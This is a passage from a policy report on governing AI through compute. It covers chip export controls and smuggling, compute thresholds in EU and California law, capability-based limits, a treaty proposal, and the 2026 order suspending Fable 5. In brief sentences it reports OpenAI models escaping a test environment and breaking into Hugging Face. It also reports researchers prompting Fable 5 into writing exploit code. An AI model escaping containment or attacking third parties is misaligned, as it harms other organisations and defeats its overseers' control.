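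Activity would most likely shift to countries outside the five, or to a larger number of small rentals. The rule also controls the movement of chips rather than the sale of computing, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

### Chinese chips and more efficient training

China's own chips are a weaker substitute so far. David Feith, a former US official, testified that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cited estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of American production. A B300 calculates roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output that year would equal very roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s.

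These estimates may be too low if China solves its shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Methamphetamine producers' substitutes were also weak at first but later improved.

More efficient training also reduces the number of chips developers need, but nobody can say by how many. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to cope with the H800's slower connections, and the company put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. Some of this work was a response to the controls, but developers everywhere are cutting the computing they need. DeepSeek also published its methods, which American companies can use on many more chips.

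### Location checks and other controls built into chips

A chip that could prove where it is would make smuggling easier to detect. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time *t* sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. To fake the reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, since copying its serial number would not be enough.

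The check cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline. That would eventually look suspicious, but if servers do stay boxed for months, as Huang testified, many honest buyers' chips would be offline too.

Ansari rates 20 controls on chips and data centres by how ready they are. The five below are for monitoring, and most deal with renting better than a location check would.

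| Control | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Customers who use many chips | Usable now | Misses privately owned data centres |
| Software that classifies workloads | AI training, with 95% accuracy in published tests | Usable now if customers cooperate | Untested against customers who disguise their work |
| Power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
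| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a rental | Near-term | Customers can split their work among providers |
| Operation counters in the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

Some designs would enforce a limit as well as measure use. One would put thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip. These circuits would count down an allowance and stop the chip if nobody renewed it. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain counters, but these are for finding faults, and an owner with access to the chip's control software could tamper with them.

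Manufacturers can add new circuits only to chips they have not yet made. A software update could add a location check to some chips already in use, but the owner would have to install it, and a smuggler has no reason to. The millions of chips already sold would therefore remain outside the system until they wear out or become too slow to matter.

Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely. The whole process would therefore take at least five and a half years. By then, on the central estimate of how fast costs will fall, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost about $10,000. Chip-making may also have spread to more countries, which would weaken the chokepoint.

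Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The first would require location checks on exported chips. Passing it soon would matter more than perfecting the technology first, because the checks will not cover chips sold in the meantime.

### How much computing the controls denied

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share was falling. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the share to about 8%.

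The effect of the controls depends on what China would have bought without them, which nobody knows. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. American companies have since increased their spending so steeply that China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls.

The table shows four shares China might have had of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. It compares each with the roughly 2.5 million China actually had (1.2 million bought legally or made domestically, 0.66 million smuggled, and 0.67 million rented, which is the low bound). The last column converts the shortfall into time, using Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year.

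| China's share without controls | Computing it would have had | Denied on balance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | None | None |
| 15% | 3 million | 0.5 million | 1 month |
| 20% | 4 million | 1.5 million | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 million | 2.5 million | 5 months |

At a 20% share, smuggling and renting would have made up for just under half of the 2.8 million chips that China could not get from legal or domestic sources. If the new rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, the delay would grow from three months to five. If renting was close to its upper bound, the controls had not reduced China's access to computing power by the end of 2025.

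The delay is probably longer for the largest models, because smuggled chips tend to arrive in scattered batches, and a developer cannot easily combine them with chips rented in another country for a single training run. A company's total computing power also determines how many customers it can serve, and a shortage still limits that number after its best model has caught up.

The controls cost buyers money as well. Reuters reported that Alibaba's subsidiary paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies. At 5% interest, each year of waiting for that capacity would cost $210 million. Buyers of smuggled chips must also pay middlemen and probably cannot count on the manufacturer for repairs.

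Supporters of the controls point to Feith's evidence that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly of limited computing power. They would have had less reason to complain if other routes had replaced all the computing power lost to the controls. But American developers also complain of shortages, so this is modest evidence.

Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to use Huawei's chips and immature software when it could buy from Nvidia. Now such companies buy from Huawei and help it find and fix problems in its products. On this view, the United States gave up sales and influence for a brief delay and will face a stronger competitor afterwards.

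The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips, but China was already trying to make its own, and its government had set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. Separate restrictions on chip-making machines, including ASML's most advanced ones, also limit China's supply. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is smaller than the shortfall in the lower two rows of the table, and Huawei would have made some of those chips without the controls. So far the controls have probably deprived China of more computing power than they have led it to produce. That could change within a few years if Chinese factories improve quickly. Allowing H200 sales will not necessarily prevent this, since the Chinese government can still tell its companies to buy from Huawei.

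### Small groups need few chips

Export controls can slow a state even if some chips are still smuggled, because a state's AI programme depends on the total number of chips it has. If controls halve that number, the state can train and run roughly half as much. A small group, by contrast, needs only one successful purchase. Sixty-six chips would be a large investment for most such groups, but that is only a ten-thousandth of the median estimate of the number smuggled.

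Most small groups wouldn't need a smuggler anyway. The controls apply by country, so a group in Europe or the United States can buy or rent chips legally, and the new rule's threshold of 760 H100s is far more than such a group would want. The most worrying specialised models may need very few chips. Training AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could carry out in about three days.

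Chip controls can still hinder small groups indirectly. A group that cannot afford to train a powerful general model may be waiting for a company or state to publish one, and a chip shortage can delay that release.

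## Limits on training compute

Export controls restrict who can get chips. A government can instead regulate what developers do with the chips. Most such rules apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for governing AI through computing power but lists reasons why such rules might fail. Better algorithms and chips would make any limit outdated, some narrow models would be dangerous despite needing little compute, and developers would have an incentive to evade the rules.

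### The thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

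California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

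*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

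### How a fixed threshold ages

President Biden used 10^26 in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and European negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December. The table shows how much training compute a developer would need three years later to match a 2023 model trained at exactly each threshold.

| Line set in 2023 | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If it improves 6-fold a year |
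|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (European Union) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10^26 (California) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, whose estimate is uncertain. Even at the slower rate, a developer could now match the 2023 model with less than a twentieth of the compute.

The leading developers have benefited too. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had been too high. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models would stay below 10^26 even under California's broader way of counting.

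SB 53 therefore requires no release report for some of the most capable models. Anthropic probably still has to publish its safety plan, because the law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the compute threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. A new developer that reached the same ability with only training runs below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

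Europe's lower compute threshold probably still covers the leading models. But it will become outdated in the same way, and it already misses many trailing models with abilities that only the leading models had in 2023.

### What the operation count leaves out

A model's ability also depends on what people do with it after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting improvements "non-model gains". One source is using more computing power on each answer. In one experiment they cite, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by writing many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combining them. Another source is giving a model tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown flaw in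 real-world software.

Caputo warned early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), that laws around the world were based on the assumption that greater ability would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. Longer reasoning requires more computing for each answer. The expense limits its use for mass fraud, where someone might need a million answers, but is much less of an obstacle to a group that needs one good attack plan.

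The rules also don't cover small models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke past disinformation, voice-cloning and extortion campaigns into tasks, such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the computing power each task required. Ten Nvidia V100s, an old type of chip, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do these tasks well enough, which Puri acknowledges is unproven for some of the campaigns.

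Spreading a training run over many sites does not change how many operations it takes, so it provides no legal way around a threshold. It does make a breach harder to notice. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers spread across three continents. A common approximation for training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of text

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold, and much larger runs would have to pass far more data between sites. Still, training across multiple sites is likely to improve, which would weaken controls that rely on spotting one enormous data centre.

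### Lowering the line

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The cost of a training run at the threshold shows whom the rules would then cover. The cost figures assume H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their top speed.

| Threshold | Cost of computing for one run |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million |
| 10^25 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million |
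| 10^23 | $140,000 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a government would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations in just under four years to keep covering that ability. Chips would also be cheaper by then, so a training run at the new threshold would cost about $40,000. The rule would cover many university laboratories and small start-ups, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and regulators would have to find them all.

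Even a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. Those forecasts may be too high if outsiders have overestimated how much compute companies use, as they did for Claude. A fixed threshold can thus become both too strict and too lax, covering more ordinary developers while missing more capable models.

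This is already a political dispute. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

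Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could manage. But the threshold would rise while dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop, so it would stop covering models with a given ability just as more people acquired that ability.

There may be no workable compute threshold for misuse that needs only a small model. Puri compared the harmful campaigns with ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training systems that recommend products. Each ordinary task needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

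### Rules on companies

A law can instead regulate the company, whatever the size of each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that legal duties apply once a company's spending on AI research reaches a threshold, for example $1 billion a year. The duties would cover models the company uses only internally, the tools it builds around them and how it protects its secrets. Goemans and colleagues also recommend complementing rules on models with rules on companies and cloud services.

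This repair deals well with Kaplan's disclosure, because a company that spends billions on research would have duties even if its best model took only 10^25 operations to train. SB 53 already goes partway. It uses a revenue test to decide which developers must publish a safety plan, but only among those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Although spending is a good sign of who will reach a dangerous ability first, it doesn't reliably show who will have it three years later. By the earlier cost estimate, reproducing a billion-dollar model would by then cost about a million dollars, so a company could do it while staying far below the trigger.

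### Limits based on measured ability

A limit based on what a model can do would not become outdated as training gets cheaper. A model that can break into well-defended networks is equally dangerous whether training it cost a billion dollars or a thousand.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits of roughly this kind for the leading developers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested basing them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

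To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text and record the probability p it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Over N pieces,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the loss from which perplexity is calculated has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

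Kaplan's main objection is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
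| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also failed to track capability in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. In crime prevention, this kind of shift is called displacement by method. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a common limit would first require a common test.

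These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. The larger gap is in enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

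Kaplan prefers to measure models after all their training, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much they speed up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the results. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

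Such tests can also miss abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot anticipate every tool users will later attach to a model. They suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do within a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could ever do.

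A government could also define the limit by the harm a model might cause. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This would limit the rule to serious cases, but someone would have to predict the harm before release.

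Limits based on a model's abilities solve the ageing problem better than the other fixes, but they still require the regulator to know that a model exists. Auditors can work inside five leading companies but not inside five thousand small developers, and a malicious user will not submit a model for testing. Compute thresholds are still an easy way to decide which models to test first.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

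All these rules allow dangerous training under certain conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, proposes an agreement that would stop such training. A coalition led by the United States and China would aim to prevent anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability, until people know how to do so safely.

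The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be allowed but monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes the rules harder to verify. Members could act against a country that refused to comply, using force as a last resort.

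Better algorithms would weaken the cap, because each year they would let a developer do more with 10^24 operations. Cheaper chips would not weaken it directly, since it limits operations rather than spending. The draft allows a technical body to revise the limits, but someone with 16 unregistered chips could train in secret however low the cap went. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed for a year perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. The table shows how long it would take for better algorithms to make that enough to match today's larger models.

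| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until 16 chips match a 10^24 model | Years until they match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 3.5 |

A secret run of this size would break the monitoring rule, but the group would have no registered cluster for anyone to inspect.

**Chip registration** would work best soon after the agreement began. A few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones at the factory. Chips already sold are much harder to count. A thousand hidden H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in about 29 days, and that is only one in every 20,000 of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. Smuggling into China shows that far larger numbers can easily disappear from official records. Old chips eventually fail, so registration could become more complete over time if governments prevented new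 unregistered production.

**Inspection.** Large data centres use so much electricity that other countries can find them, and inspectors can then check what the chips are doing. Falling costs make this harder, because a dangerous run would then fit into an ordinary building. Someone might also link dozens of clusters that are each just under the limit. The slow connections between them would make training less efficient but, as INTELLECT-1 showed, still possible.

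**Limits on research.** Based on the table above, limits on research are the most important part of the agreement. If a research ban cut progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a small group would need almost 12 more years to match a 10^26 model. These limits are also the hardest to enforce, because satellites can't detect ideas and a researcher can test many of them on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, which work better in a large company than among a few friends.

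Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue that most efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. If they are right, a ban on those runs would slow the search for better methods even if enforcement of the research limits were imperfect.

Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledge that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will does not exist. The plan could delay dangerous AI development by years, perhaps a decade. It could not recall the open-weight models people already have, and it becomes less effective each year that governments wait to adopt it.

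### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Dangerous capabilities might one day require so little equipment that no inspector could find it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a general version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a hypothetical discovery that lets anyone make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

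Bostrom's argument starts from three present conditions. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, countries cannot reliably stop one another from causing global harm, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. If a sufficiently cheap and destructive technology appeared under these conditions, devastation would be almost certain. Society could try not to invent the technology, but Bostrom doubts that it could hold back every dangerous invention everywhere. It could try to change people's motives, but halving the number of would-be attackers would not help much if one is enough to cause the devastation. The remaining option is policing that stops almost every attempt before it happens. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software that alerts officials to suspicious behaviour.

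He says safety would require this in such a world, but he does not recommend building it now. His reasoning fits the earlier arithmetic on rare catastrophes, where stopping most attempts was not enough.

One reply is that such surveillance could itself be a catastrophe. A government that could see everything would be very hard to remove and might use the system against its opponents. Bostrom accepts that this is a serious risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows how to estimate.

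Surveilling everyone would also produce an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and that a system classifies 99.9% of people correctly. It would flag nearly all the plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in 8,000 flagged people would be a plotter. Further checks could narrow the list, but each would miss some plotters and intrude further on many innocent people.

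A third reply is that defence need not lag behind. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for deliberately developing technologies that favour defenders, such as better protection against infection and more secure software. If these make attacks less destructive, society can tolerate some attempts. This approach is promising for cyberattacks, because a repaired flaw no longer helps the attacker, but it would not help against a weapon for which no adequate defence exists.

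Governments can also monitor materials instead of people. Training a model still requires chips, and building a biological weapon still requires physical supplies. When a dangerous project requires something rare, officials can monitor the few sellers. Cheap AI training removes one chokepoint, but most attacks have others. Bostrom's conclusion follows only for a harm that is cheap to cause, passes through no remaining chokepoint and has no good defence.

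### Deterring companies

The evidence that deterrence works on companies is weaker than one might expect, given that governments can watch and punish a company more easily than a secret group. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review of studies of laws, punishments and regulation aimed at corporate offending. It found that punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect. Regular inspections worked better, particularly when regulators also advised companies on how to comply, and a combination of approaches worked best. Many of the studies had weak designs, and the offences ranged from pollution to price-fixing, so we cannot infer from the review how an AI company would react.

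The penalties in AI laws may be too small to deter companies by themselves. Suppose proper testing would delay a release and cost a company €10 million in sales. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so skipping the test would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. Under the European Act, a €15 million fine would make skipping the test unprofitable if regulators caught at least two offenders in three. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, and catching one in 30 would be enough. Bad publicity, lost customers and resignations may hurt a company more than the fine.

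The first large test of deterrence in court is under way. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state sued within about four months of the July attack, which is quick for corporate litigation. A large award could persuade other developers to spend more on safeguards. But this case was easy to detect because the victim was another company and the breach became public. A company that skips a test and causes no visible harm is much less likely to face a lawsuit.

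OpenAI had also changed its behaviour before the suit. Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Fear of legal liability may have contributed to either decision, but so may concern for safety and reputation. Nobody can yet measure the suit's effect on other developers.

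### The threat of sabotage between states

Courts cannot use fines to make a rival state comply with compute limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The reasoning is that rivals would have strong reasons to stop a state close to building superintelligence, because that state could soon dominate them or lose control of the system. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could escalate to bombing the data centre. A state that expects this has less reason to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the threat more stable by agreeing in advance how a conflict would escalate, placing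 data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect projects.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the threatened retaliation comes afterward. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a government must use incomplete intelligence to judge how close its rival is to building one. It might attack too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait too long. There is also no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance, and a threat works poorly if the other side cannot tell what would trigger it.

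The threat to disable a rival's AI project becomes less credible as training requires less compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 460 after three years. Those would draw roughly 650 kilowatts, little enough to hide in a factory. A government could also run copies of the project at several sites, and its rivals would have to find and disable all of them.

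Sabotage might still slow the largest projects, which will always need more equipment than the projects that follow them. But it has to succeed before training ends. Once the weights exist, the state can copy them to another site within hours, so destroying the data centre would no longer remove the model.

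## Access to model weights

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Within hours, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Anthropic could cut off access because customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw a model this way.

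### The order against Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong protections against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

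Accounts differ on how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all the older and weaker models it tested on the same task could write the same exploit code. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

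The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so the company withdrew both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

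### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order applied to people from every country, even though the main rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China.

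Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The legal question is whether a model's answer to a prompt gives the user controlled technology, when the user never sees the weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export agency, had already exempted rented computing when it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it.

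The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign developer could copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts finished software, which a skilled engineer could also take apart and copy. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible basis because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

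In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. A company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left open whether existing law covers remote access.

### Did users switch to GLM-5.2?

The day after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the timing was no coincidence.

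The order may have influenced when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, points out that companies rarely launch models on a Saturday and suggests that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of ill feeling toward Anthropic. But the order cannot explain why the model existed. Z.ai could not have trained it overnight, and a Chinese technology outlet reported on 14 June that some subscribers had begun testing it a couple of days earlier (新智元, *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放*, 2026).

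This counts as displacement only if people switched because of the order. The best evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 before the order. Anthropic's coding tool can label each proposed code change with the model that helped write it. The table shows the models on those labels.

| Period | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
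|---|---|---|
| Three days before the order | 82.3% | Not given |
| During the suspension | 0.9% | 74.6% |
| Two weeks after access returned | 26.9% | Not given |

Most of the work therefore moved to an older model from the same company. The programmers also kept up their pace, proposing 5.0 changes a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. The low figure after the model's return is weak evidence that they had lost trust in Anthropic, because the company had capped how much subscribers could use Fable 5 and made its filters stricter. The labels cover only work done with Claude, so they cannot show how many of these programmers also tried GLM-5.2.

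OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can use models from many companies, so its traffic data allows comparison between suppliers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, used this data to argue that Z.ai took customers from Anthropic. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7%.

The daily figures suggest instead that users came to Z.ai for its new model. In the three days after the order, traffic to Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. Z.ai's traffic jumped only on 16 and 17 June, when the new model became available on OpenRouter. If people had been leaving Anthropic for any available Chinese model, Z.ai's traffic should have risen somewhat earlier, although two of those three days were a weekend.

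The reported shares also seem to leave out GLM-5.1, which already had almost 2% of the traffic in early June. Counting both models, Z.ai's weekly traffic grew by roughly 1.9 trillion tokens between the week of the order and the end of June, while Anthropic's fell by 0.3 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its share of the growing market, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens a week than it did. Even if all of Anthropic's lost traffic went to Z.ai, it would explain about a sixth of Z.ai's gain using the first figure, or about half using the second.

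Use of Chinese models was already growing fast. *The ATOM Report* (2026), published before the order, found that their share of open-model use on OpenRouter had risen from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. One reason is price, as GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8.

The 19-day ban was probably too short to show its full effect. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that companies usually need several months to change AI systems, though some experts it quotes thought the ban had increased demand for GLM-5.2. All this evidence concerns ordinary customers, so we can infer little from it about where an attacker would have gone.

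### Theft

A closed model's abilities can reach outsiders in three main ways, each of which needs a different control: someone steals the weights, someone copies the abilities by distillation, or a rival develops a model with similar abilities and publishes its weights.

The safeguard against theft is security at the company that holds the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security according to the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

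| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
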